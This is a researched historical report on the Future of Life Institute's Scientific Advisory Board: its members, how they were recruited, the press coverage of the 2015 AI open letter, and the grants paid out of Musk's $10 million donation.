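# The Future of Life Institute's Scientific Advisory Board, 2014 to 2020

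## Who sat on the board, and what was it for?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Five people founded it in the Boston area in the spring of 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; and two graduate students, Viktoriya Krakovna of Harvard and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University, Tegmark's wife. Volunteers ran FLI in 2014; it now has more than 35 full-time staff. Its Scientific Advisory Board had about 14 outside advisers, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Morgan Freeman, Alan Alda and two winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics.

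The founders wanted to reduce existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control. People in the field treat such risks as a separate category because an existential disaster, unlike an ordinary one, would leave no survivors, or none who could rebuild. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes FLI's mission as "to catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future.

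That centre (CSER) is a research group at the University of Cambridge, and FLI's founders regarded it as one of three sister organisations. The others were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which studied the technical side of safe AI. In June 2014 Krakovna distinguished FLI from them by its focus on outreach. MIRI had just announced that it would stick to technical research and leave outreach to others, and the Oxford and Cambridge groups leaned more towards research than FLI did. FLI was also near Harvard and MIT. Public figures such as Hawking and Freeman were obviously useful for outreach, more than they would have been to a group of mathematicians writing proofs.

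Local scientists and other volunteers did the daily work. They met to brainstorm, and smaller groups worked on individual projects, such as improving Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk or bringing AI researchers together to write safety guidelines. Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, supplied the seed money. The index of posts in LessWrong's *Future of Life Institute* shows that Krakovna was advertising jobs at FLI by November 2015.

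### Directors and advisers

A US nonprofit's board of directors is legally responsible for it, controls its money, chooses its chief executive and decides what it does. At FLI the directors are the five founders. FLI's *Our people* lists Tegmark as chair, Aguirre as president and chief executive, Chita-Tegmark as secretary, and Tallinn and Krakovna as members. The Scientific Advisory Board had no such powers. Its members could lend their names or give opinions, which the directors were free to ignore.

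People at the time didn't always distinguish the two boards. When Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute advertised FLI's opening event, it called Tallinn, Alda, the geneticist George Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek "board members", though only Tallinn was a director. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* uses the same phrase for the people who founded FLI in May 2014. Anyone who put the two statements together would wrongly conclude that Alda had helped to found the organisation and shared legal responsibility for it.

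### The launch at MIT

FLI opened to the public on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion in an MIT auditorium, titled "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". Wikipedia's editors date the founding to March, so the organisation probably existed on paper for a couple of months before the event. Alan Alda moderated the panel. Americans knew him from the television comedy MASH, but he had also worked on the science series Scientific American Frontiers, which made him a natural choice.

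Of the six people on stage, Alda, Church and Wilczek were advisers and Tallinn was a founder. The other two were Ting Wu, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, and Andrew McAfee of MIT's Center for Digital Business. Tegmark (2014) set out the panellists' subjects in *FLI launch event @ MIT*. Church took synthetic biology, the engineering of living things to order. Wilczek took near-term AI and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Tallinn took the more speculative topics of long-term AI and the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Wu covered personal genetics, and McAfee covered the wealth that automation might create and how unequally it might be distributed.

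Biology got as many speakers as AI in that programme, so FLI did not yet show the single-minded concern with AI that later made it famous. None of the panellists was an AI researcher. A theoretical physicist spoke about the near-term questions and a software engineer turned philanthropist spoke about the distant ones, although Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent AI researchers in the world, was on FLI's list of advisers within three weeks of the event.

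Wilczek had already written about the topic in April, in a Huffington Post article with Hawking, Russell and Tegmark. The article, prompted by the film *Transcendence*, was about complacency over superintelligent machines. The University of Cambridge (2014) summarized it as a call for more research on the possible risks of AI. All three of Tegmark's co-authors later joined the board.

### The roster

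Thirteen people certainly or very probably served on the board. Two versions of Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute* give the best overview. The first, saved some time after June 2018, describes the board as it stood in 2017 and names eight of its 14 members. The second, from March 2022, also gives a total of 14 and names nine, plus Hawking as a former member. The remaining names come from scattered notices. For instance, the Future of Life Institute (2015) mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's place on its "science advisory board" while recommending a New Yorker article about him.

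The table gives the earliest and latest dates at which such a notice places each person on the board. Members may have joined earlier or left later. Francesca Rossi, for example, may have served for years before the 2022 list.

| Name | Field | Reason for fame | Earliest dated listing | Latest dated listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Alda | Acting, science communication | Starred in MASH | May 2014 | March 2022 |
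| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | Wrote *Superintelligence* | November 2015 | November 2015 |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Economics | Co-wrote *The Second Machine Age* | None | None |
| George Church | Genetics | Started the Personal Genome Project | May 2014 | March 2022 |
| Sandra Faber | Astronomy | Research on the formation of galaxies | March 2022 | March 2022 |
| Morgan Freeman | Acting, science communication | Academy Award; hosted *Through the Wormhole* | June 2014 | March 2022 |
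| Stephen Hawking | Cosmology | Theory of black holes; *A Brief History of Time* | June 2014 | 2017 |
| Elon Musk | Business | Founded SpaceX; runs Tesla | January 2015 | March 2022 |
| Saul Perlmutter | Cosmology | Nobel Prize in Physics, 2011 | 2017 | March 2022 |
| Martin Rees | Astronomy | Former Astronomer Royal; co-founded CSER | Undated | Undated |
| Francesca Rossi | Computer science (AI) | Research on AI and its ethics | March 2022 | March 2022 |
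| Stuart Russell | Computer science (AI) | Co-wrote the standard textbook on AI | June 2014 | March 2022 |
| Frank Wilczek | Physics | Nobel Prize in Physics, 2004 | May 2014 | March 2022 |

The evidence is weakest for Rees and Brynjolfsson. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile, *Baron Martin Rees*, places Rees on the board. This is a secondhand source, but the claim is plausible because Rees had founded a similar organisation with Tallinn. There is no dated listing for Brynjolfsson.

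The table's 13 names fall short of the official figure. Without Faber, who may have joined late, the table has 12 people for 2017, while Wikipedia's editors counted 14. Adding Alan Guth, the MIT cosmologist who proposed that the early universe expanded rapidly, and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, would bring the total to 14. Both work in fields where Tegmark has published. Neither encyclopedia list includes them, but both lists are partial, so this is weak evidence against their membership. Their membership is likely but unconfirmed.

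Musk was probably not among the first members. When Krakovna introduced FLI online in June 2014, she named Russell, Church and Hawking as its notable advisers, and a reader who had looked through the list remarked that all but two were scientists. Those two were Alda and Freeman, and Musk would have been a third. He first appears as a member in The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015), a 12 January report on FLI's open letter about AI research. So he most likely joined in the second half of 2014, and in any case before FLI announced his $10 million donation on 15 January 2015.

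Two board members were Nobel laureates. Wilczek shared the 2004 physics prize for work on the strong nuclear force, which binds the particles inside atomic nuclei. Perlmutter shared the 2011 physics prize for the discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Hawking never won a Nobel. Guth and Koch have not won one either, so the count is still two if they belong on the list.

Five of the board's 13 members made their names in physics or astronomy: Hawking, Wilczek, Perlmutter, Rees and Faber. Guth would make it six. Only Russell and Rossi were AI researchers, though a generous count could reach four by adding Bostrom, a philosopher, and Brynjolfsson, an economist, who both wrote about the consequences of AI. Church was a biologist. This is an odd mixture for an organisation worried above all about AI. If FLI had chosen its advisers purely for technical guidance, it would presumably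 have recruited more of them from computer science departments.

The board was also almost entirely male, with 13 men and one woman in 2017 by Wikipedia's editors' count. The 2022 version of the article lists two women, Rossi and Faber, but doesn't show which of them joined first. It still gives the total as 14. One of the two women may have taken the place left by Hawking's death in 2018, or an editor may have added a name without updating the total.

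### How the members came to join

Tegmark did most of the recruiting, and Krakovna credited him with assembling the board. When a reader asked how FLI had recruited Freeman and Alda, she replied that both cared about science and the future and that Tegmark already had connections with them, though she did not say what the connections were.

Many of the scientists came from circles the founders already belonged to. Four of FLI's 13 known advisers had ties to CSER in Cambridge. Rees had founded it in 2012 with Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price, Hawking and Russell sat on its advisory board with Tegmark before FLI existed, and Church advised it too. Other advisers came from MIT. Wilczek taught physics there, as Tegmark did, and Brynjolfsson, who also worked there in 2014, had written *The Second Machine Age* with McAfee, a panellist at the launch.

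Physics also featured in the founders' careers. The Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* describes Tegmark as a "serial founder of non-profits". Another of these is the Foundational Questions Institute, which he founded with Aguirre and others to fund research on basic problems in physics and cosmology. By 2014 the two men therefore had years of experience bringing eminent physicists together. Faber spent her career at Santa Cruz, Aguirre's university. These ties are circumstantial. They make the disproportionate number of cosmologists easy to understand, but there is no record of who approached whom.

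In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published as *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...* (Wiblin and Harris 2022), Tegmark traced the founding of FLI to a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything unless he put some time into fixing it. He had been complaining that people didn't take AI safety seriously, so he had to do something to make it mainstream. He dated the resolution to 1 January 2015, which can't explain the founding of FLI, because FLI had held its launch seven months earlier. The date is also implausible for the Puerto Rico conference, which he credits to the same resolution but which opened on 2 January 2015. Perhaps he meant the New Year of 2014. Whatever the date, wanting to move a fringe worry into the mainstream gave him good reason to begin with people whom the mainstream already respected.

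An acquaintance at MIRI remembered that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark had visited earlier, during the tour for Tegmark's book *Our Mathematical Universe*. Tegmark said he was thinking of giving more time to existential risk and asked how he could help. The acquaintance made a modest request, and later joked about not having known that one could ask for a stellar advisory board and a new organisation at MIT.

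### What the advisers had to do

Formally, nothing. No charter for the Scientific Advisory Board is on record, and no list of duties, schedule of meetings or term of office.

The available evidence is Krakovna's informal description from June 2014. She wrote that the board was not only there for prestige, and that local members came to FLI's meetings while some of the others took part in projects remotely. She gave no names, but Church, Wilczek and Brynjolfsson all worked in the Boston area at the time, so they are the most likely to have attended. The meetings she meant were FLI's ordinary brainstorming sessions, where advisers joined the volunteers. That is real involvement, but much less than a committee reviewing an organisation's plans would have, and there is no record of the advisers meeting as a body. Krakovna was also writing to attract volunteers and donors, which gave her some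 reason to make the board sound busy.

She did explain one member's role. When another reader asked why Freeman, an actor, sat on a *scientific* advisory board, she answered that he was an experienced science communicator who could advise on outreach. The Future of Life Institute's *Morgan Freeman* describes him similarly and adds that he had hosted the documentary series *Through the Wormhole* since 2010. A third participant said that FLI had only one advisory board and called it scientific because nearly everyone on it was a scientist.

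Membership seems to have been open-ended. Alda, Church, Freeman, Russell and Wilczek were all on the list by mid-June 2014, and all five were still there in March 2022. FLI probably left each name up until somebody had a reason to take it down, though it may have renewed their appointments from time to time.

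## How did the famous names affect FLI's press coverage?

Hawking and Musk helped get FLI's first big project, the 2015 open letter, into newspapers around the world. They also made the coverage focus more on human extinction, which the letter's organisers had tried to keep in the background. Much of this would probably have happened without the Scientific Advisory Board, since both men signed the letter and were already well known for warning about AI.

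### Headlines before the launch

The Independent published the April 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with only Hawking's name in the headline. A note at the end named the other three, including Russell, the only AI researcher among them.

The text was less sensational than its subject. It covered autonomous weapons and the economic upheaval that Brynjolfsson and McAfee had described before turning to machines that outthink people. The four argued that no law of physics rules out such machines, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. They compared humanity's response to getting a message from aliens due in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on. They complained that little serious research was under way outside a few nonprofit institutes,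 and FLI was one of the four institutes they named. FLI was therefore mentioned in a national newspaper before it had held a public event, though it owed this at least as much to Tegmark, who co-wrote the piece and co-founded FLI, as to Hawking.

In October 2014 Musk called AI our "biggest existential threat", and in early December Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published the same month, opens with the media "buzzing" over comments by Musk and Hawking and a new book by Bostrom. All three men were on FLI's board by mid-January 2015. But there is no sign that FLI was involved in the interviews or the book, so reporters would have been interested in them anyway.

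### What the 2015 open letter asked for

The letter came out of a conference on AI safety that FLI held in Puerto Rico over the first weekend of January 2015. FLI's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), gives the attendance as 79. FLI invited no reporters because it wanted the researchers to speak freely, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI published the letter on Sunday 11 January.

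The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. Its signatories said that AI was improving steadily and could bring huge benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", saying "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document suggested research topics in fields from law and economics to computer security. The signatories did not ask for a ban, a pause or a new law. The most negative word in the letter is probably "pitfalls", and only the attached document mentions the fear of superintelligent machines.

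Over 70 people had signed the letter by the first day, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Register counted more than 150 a day later. FLI's total was over 8,600 at the end of the year, and its page now shows 11,251. The later figures include members of the public, who could also sign. At least one journalist signed and told readers how to do the same, so the coverage produced some of the signatures.

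Many of the early signatories were leading AI researchers. They included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. FLI put such people first. In its list of prominent signatories, Russell is at the top, Musk is 37th and Hawking is 46th. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on FLI's website as the work of "top AI researchers from industry and academia".

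### What reporters made of it

Most reporters put the famous names first. ITPro's headline was *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, and the line below it named Musk. The Register's headline began "Hawking and friends". The news agency AFP named no one in the headline of *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), but its reporter began with Hawking, Tallinn and Musk. The University of Washington's press office was an exception. Its article *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) led with the university's own two signatories and mentioned Hawking and Musk as others who had signed.

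Reporters could also be lurid without any celebrities, because stories about machines turning on their makers were familiar long before Musk took an interest in them. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), published on the technology site CNET, listed DeepMind's founders first among the signatories, much as FLI would have wished, but its first sentence was about a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind.

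Three other reports are useful to compare with The Register's: TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015), Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* and BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*.

| Report | Advisers named as board members | Opening description of the letter | Coverage of the request for research |
|---|---|---|---|
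| The Register | Hawking, Musk, Freeman | A call for greater caution | Short quotations, and a summary of the attached document |
| TechCentral.ie | Musk, Freeman, Hawking | A warning that AI needs more precautions | Some detail on economic research |
| Gizmodo | Hawking, Musk, Rees, Church, Bostrom | A push for responsible oversight | Long quotations, and a statement that nobody wanted a ban |
| BBC News | None | A pledge to make AI research benefit mankind | Examples of short-term and long-term research |

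All four accounts mentioned the request for research, but well below the headline. The BBC's headline nearly reversed the request, since the signatories wanted more research of a certain kind and had not promised to rein anything in. Gizmodo's account was the fullest and most sympathetic, perhaps because its reporter had signed the letter.

Three of the four reporters used the board to explain what FLI was, which made sense because the organisation was eight months old and few readers had heard of it. Gizmodo's list also removes most of the doubt about whether Rees was a member, and FLI's annual report does the same for Brynjolfsson.

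The mentions of Freeman are the best evidence that the board itself affected coverage. Hawking and Musk had signed, so they would have been in these stories even if they hadn't advised FLI. Freeman had not signed, as The Register's sub-editor pointed out in a joke, and he had no expertise in AI. Two reporters still gave him half a sentence each, and his place on the board was the only reason to mention him.

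Hawking's and Musk's signatures had a larger effect because they gave reporters an excuse to repeat what the two men had said before. The Register, TechCentral.ie and the BBC all added Hawking's December warning about the end of the human race, which has no counterpart in the letter. The Register's reporter noticed that the letter was much more upbeat than either man. A handful of reports can't show how common this was across the world's press, but a reporter with an hour to write the story could look up what a famous signatory had said about AI and find a quotation far more exciting than anything in the letter.

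### Hawking's appearances and FLI's press count

Hawking continued to speak about AI through 2015. In the summer he took questions on the discussion site Reddit in an "Ask Me Anything" session. These sessions are normally live, but the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) explains that users had sent in their questions first and that Hawking would answer later. He also spoke at a Google conference, where, according to FLI's annual report, he explained the goals of the "beneficial AI movement". FLI gave no date or title for the talk. It called him "FLI's advisor" in the report and listed both appearances among the signs that the movement was growing, but did not claim to have organised either.

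FLI also reported that over 1,000 articles had "featured FLI and its members" that year. The same page lists three interviews on NPR, the American public radio network, three on television news, and eight Huffington Post articles by FLI members.

The larger number is hard to interpret. FLI did not explain how it had counted, or whether a wire story printed by 50 newspapers was one article or 50. It also isn't clear who the "members" were. Elsewhere in the report FLI wrote of "FLI's Stuart Russell", who was an adviser and not on the staff, so an article about Musk's opinions on AI might have qualified even if its author had never heard of FLI. FLI gave no figure for 2014 to compare it with, and the total covers Musk's donation and a second letter, on autonomous weapons, as well as the first letter. The total does show that FLI was getting plenty of coverage for a group of volunteers, but not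 how much of that coverage was due to the board or whether the articles were any good.

A count of how often journalists quoted Hawking or Musk on AI, compared with AI researchers, would be more informative. The two closest academic studies take other approaches. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2018) compiled a chronology of public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on government documents in Europe and the United States. He called the people who issued them "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. He found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. He also recommended research on the networks between expanding experts and on the origins of institutes that study future risks, a description that fits FLI and its board well.

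Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, analysed Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that people associated the risks of AI mostly with existential risk, and that this association became popular "after the fourth quarter of 2014". They attributed its popularity to public statements by experts, since no disaster had occurred to trigger it. The timing fits the interviews that Musk and Hawking gave in autumn 2014 and FLI's letter of January 2015 about equally well, so the study can't separate their effects.

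### The complaint about celebrity warnings

Popular Science attacked the coverage within days of the letter. Its writer blamed lazy journalists for repeatedly quoting "the same non-AI researchers" until Musk and Hawking had become "the collective voice of AI panic". The writer pointed out that the BBC and CNET reporters had not quoted anyone who had worked on the letter.

Two people who had worked on it agreed. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the magazine that the popular press always went for the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over. The organisers had hoped to show that this was only one possible worry, and not a big one for most researchers. Selman was more concerned about systems that pursue a goal in a way their designers did not expect, such as mortgage software that breaks privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Krakovna was alarmed that reporters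 had written almost exclusively about superintelligence, when FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

Her complaint was fair about the letter, but FLI existed to reduce existential risk, and two of its best-known advisers had spent the autumn warning that AI might destroy humanity. Reporters who concluded that FLI was worried about extinction were therefore right about the organisation, even though they had misdescribed the letter. That same week, Musk announced his donation to FLI and said that civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. Popular Science's writer then added a note conceding that the article had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

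Krakovna (2015) complained that May, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, that the media focused "relentlessly" on Bill Gates and two of FLI's advisers, Musk and Hawking. She directed readers to a survey of AI researchers' opinions by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found that believers and sceptics largely agreed that a few bright people should work on the problem, without panic or bans.

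The most organised criticism came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for policies to speed up innovation. Its president, Robert Atkinson, held a panel discussion on superintelligence on 30 June 2015, with Russell among the speakers. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that Atkinson accused some of the panellists of Luddism. He argued that AI could help to end world hunger, but that apocalyptic talk might turn people against it. Russell replied that whether AI became a threat depended on the choices people made. Nate Soares of MIRI said that nobody was asking researchers to stop. He objected that billions of dollars went into making AI more capable and very little into making it pursue human goals.

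In December, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists", with Musk and Hawking as its examples, for its annual Luddite Award. A separate nomination, for campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", also featured Hawking. ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of the public vote in a field of ten. The poll was online and open to anyone, so the figure is a weak measure of opinion. Atkinson conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite and that Musk was a major funder of AI research, but he feared that their warnings would frighten the public and policymakers into supporting less research.

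ITIF's award for "alarmists" would hardly have made the news without the celebrities ITIF was criticizing. The Independent named two of them in its headline, *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016). Even ITIF's critics were vague about who had signed what. A Gizmodo Australia writer who objected to the nomination traced it to FLI's open letter and listed Gates first among the signatories. This was probably a mistake, since Gates is not among the prominent signatories on FLI's page.

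Russell and Tegmark answered ITIF on Christmas Eve, before the vote was over, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They wrote that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda, which aimed to let AI research continue by keeping AI beneficial. They noted that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the computer age, had also worried about superhuman machines. Even if such machines were decades away, they argued, the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer. They added that investment in AI had reached record levels during the two years when the warnings were loudest.

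Russell and Tegmark's best point is about money, because Atkinson had made a prediction and the evidence in 2015 was against it. But a funding boom doesn't show that the public was well informed, and Selman and Krakovna had complained that it wasn't. Russell and Tegmark also defended Musk and Gates as celebrated innovators, and mentioned that Musk had landed a rocket a few days earlier. This is a good answer to the charge of Luddism, but it doesn't answer readers who wondered why a rocket builder was their main source on AI.

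### The comparison with Cambridge

Comparing FLI with CSER is the closest thing to a test of what the board contributed, because the two shared several advisers. In its notice of the 2015 open letter, CSER claimed Hawking and Musk as its own advisers, which makes Musk the fifth of FLI's 13 known advisers with ties to CSER. CSER had publicised the 2014 article in much the same way, describing it in *Complacency in the face of AI risk* as the work of its advisers Tegmark, Russell and Hawking, together with Wilczek.

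CSER was also involved in the events that led to the letter. *The future of artificial intelligence*, from CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, describes the Puerto Rico conference as a joint project of FLI and CSER, with funding from Tallinn. All three of CSER's founders signed the letter. But The Register, TechCentral.ie, Gizmodo and the BBC credited FLI, which had drafted the letter and published it on its website, and didn't mention CSER.

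Having Hawking and Musk as advisers was therefore not enough to get an organisation into the story. The comparison is rough, since CSER leaned towards research and may not have wanted the attention. It also doesn't show whether the letter would have done as well without famous signatories, or whether the board helped FLI to get them. The board can't have been essential for getting them, since Hawking had written an article with Tegmark before FLI's launch, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed without being a known FLI adviser. If CSER had published the letter instead, reporters could still have led with Hawking and Musk and introduced the publisher as an organisation that both men advised.

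## What did members do beyond lending their names, and did it make FLI more credible?

Between 2015 and 2018, eight of FLI's 13 known advisers did more than sign letters, either for FLI or alongside it. Russell did the most work and Musk gave the most money. Rossi, Brynjolfsson and Bostrom were also active. The advisers probably made FLI more credible with AI researchers, although several people who never joined the board helped in the same ways.

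### The Puerto Rico conference

Several advisers worked on the January 2015 conference that led to the open letter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of 11, including Russell, Rossi and Brynjolfsson. On the opening morning, Brynjolfsson spoke about AI and economics, and Russell spoke about the long-term future of AI. Rossi sat on a panel about when machines might match human intelligence. Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement by machines. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Organizer / technical agenda author* (2015) credits Bostrom's group at Oxford with helping to organise the conference and write its research agenda.

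Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* names Rossi as a member, so she was on the board by the middle of that month, seven years before the March 2022 list. She is therefore the most likely candidate for the one woman on the board in 2017.

The organisers made it easy for doubters to speak. Nobody could share another person's remarks without permission, and the programme left more than two hours free each afternoon for conversation on the beach. Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, a review of the year for FLI's newsletter, that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that nearly everyone there had signed the letter by the end. Conn worked for FLI, but Open Philanthropy, an outside American funder whose staff attended, had a similar impression. It wrote that the conference had drawn prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety and seemed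 to have led many of them to take it more seriously.

Seven members of the organising committee had no known place on FLI's board. They were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, Bart Selman of Cornell, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and DeepMind's three founders. This was a much stronger group of AI experts than the board, and FLI evidently didn't need to make people advisers to get their help.

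Later in January, after the conference, Russell and Rossi went with Tegmark and an FLI volunteer, Richard Mallah, to the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where they urged researchers to consider safety. Russell spoke to about 500 people there. In September he and Bostrom took part in a London event whose audience included many members of parliament.

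### The letters on weapons and the economy

FLI's second letter of 2015 called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), a public radio report, credits Russell with the idea. He and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, presented the letter that July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. Rossi was IJCAI's president at the time, though there is no sign that she arranged the presentation.

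Russell had help with the letter from FLI, which coordinated and hosted it and checked the signatures. The ethicist Heather Roff helped with the drafting, according to *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned* by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people as signatories within a day or so. By the end of the year, over 3,000 researchers had signed, including six past presidents of the AAAI.

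Two years later Russell and FLI made *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film about a future in which autonomous weapons are cheap, common and very hard to stop. Russell appeared at the end to warn that the technology already existed in a basic form, and he presented the film in November 2017 at a side event of the United Nations talks on conventional weapons. FLI estimated that it had around 60 million views, but it didn't lead to a ban. In FLI's next annual report Tegmark wrote that the UN effort to limit such weapons had collapsed.

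Brynjolfsson led a third letter in 2015, about AI's effect on the economy. He and a group of economists and business leaders proposed specific policies, and FLI reported over 1,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates. FLI counted the letter among its achievements, but Conn described it as the group's own initiative, inspired by the Puerto Rico conference. Brynjolfsson had co-written a bestseller on the subject, so he might well have organised something similar without FLI.

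### Advisers from other fields

Church attended a large brainstorming meeting on the risks of biotechnology in April 2015. Afterwards FLI endorsed a statement by the Cambridge Working Group, scientists worried about laboratory experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. Wilczek contributed a short story about a future of AI wars to FLI's website, and in April 2016 he took part in FLI's conference on nuclear weapons at MIT.

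Hawking and more than 3,700 other scientists signed FLI's 2017 letter supporting UN negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban. In a tribute after Hawking's death, printed in FLI's 2018 annual report, Tegmark recalled that Hawking sometimes answered his emails faster than his own graduate students did. This is one of the few direct pieces of evidence that an adviser corresponded with a director.

FLI mentioned no work by Rees, Perlmutter, Faber, Freeman or Alda in its annual reports for 2015 to 2018. It even profiled individual volunteers in those reports, so it would probably have mentioned anything substantial, though it might not have recorded a phone call or a few words of advice. Alda is known to have contributed to the launch in 2014. Rees's centre supported the Puerto Rico conference, but his own part in that is unknown.

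### Musk's $10 million

Musk's gift is the easiest contribution to measure. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89 percent of it on research grants. Musk had pledged more than 30 times the roughly $300,000 that FLI spent on everything else.

*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Elon Musk's reason for donating: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. The researchers could show Musk that serious scientists were willing to work on AI safety, but they can't have introduced him to the worry, since he had already been warning about AI for months.

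According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk's share of the first round was capped at $6 million, which FLI had to spend evenly over three years. A one-year or two-year project would therefore leave part of the later years' money unused. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which made it easier to fund shorter projects and brought the total to about $7 million. Fortune (2015) wrongly reported that all $7 million came from Musk.

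In July 2018 FLI awarded another $2 million to ten projects on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Conn (2018) confirmed in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that both rounds of grants came out of Musk's original $10 million pledge. FLI thanked Musk for his "generous donation" in all four annual reports from 2015 to 2018, so a reader could easily have thought he made several. The two rounds account for roughly $8 million of the pledge, and FLI did not explain in either announcement what happened to the rest.

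### Grants to three advisers

Three of the 37 grants in the first round went to projects led by FLI's advisers. Bostrom's was for $1,500,000, Russell's for $342,727 and Rossi's for $275,000, a total of $2,117,727. That is 30 percent of the $7.1 million FLI said it had awarded, or 32 percent of the $6.7 million total of the individual awards listed in its annual report.

| Type of grant | Number | Total | Amount for projects led by advisers |
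|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | $617,727 (13%) |
| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 (100%) |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | $0 |
| All grants | 37 | $6,704,830 | $2,117,727 (32%) |

The money went to the recipients' institutions, though grants could cover part of a researcher's salary. None of FLI's five directors led a funded project.

The centre grant made up most of the advisers' share. FLI had asked for proposals for an AI policy centre costing $500,000 to $1.5 million, and it gave Bostrom's joint Oxford and Cambridge centre the maximum. The grant's size was in line with FLI's plans, since FLI had expected to spend very roughly 20 percent of the money on policy and this grant was 22 percent of the listed total.

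Russell's and Rossi's grants were the two largest of the 32 research projects. The other 30 averaged about $138,000. FLI had told applicants by email that it expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a higher rate still for $100,000 ones. Both advisers received more than $250,000. They were senior professors and may simply have proposed larger projects. FLI did not publish the rejected proposals, so there is no way to compare what other senior applicants asked for.

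Teams submitted short grant proposals by 1 March 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reports about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts then assessed these confidentially, and a panel met in late June to make the final decisions. FLI sent its recommendations to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which paid the grants.

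Neither FLI's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), nor its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) includes a rule on whether advisers could apply or one requiring reviewers to step aside when they had a personal interest in a proposal. FLI may still have had such rules, since it promised peer review similar to that of the major US funding agencies, which normally keep reviewers away from their close colleagues' proposals. It also kept its outside reviewers' names secret, as is standard, so outsiders cannot check whether those reviewers had ties to the advisers.

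One recorded tie is that Daniel Dewey, who was heavily involved in running the competition, was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. There is no evidence that Dewey influenced the decision on Bostrom's centre, or that any adviser judged their own proposal.

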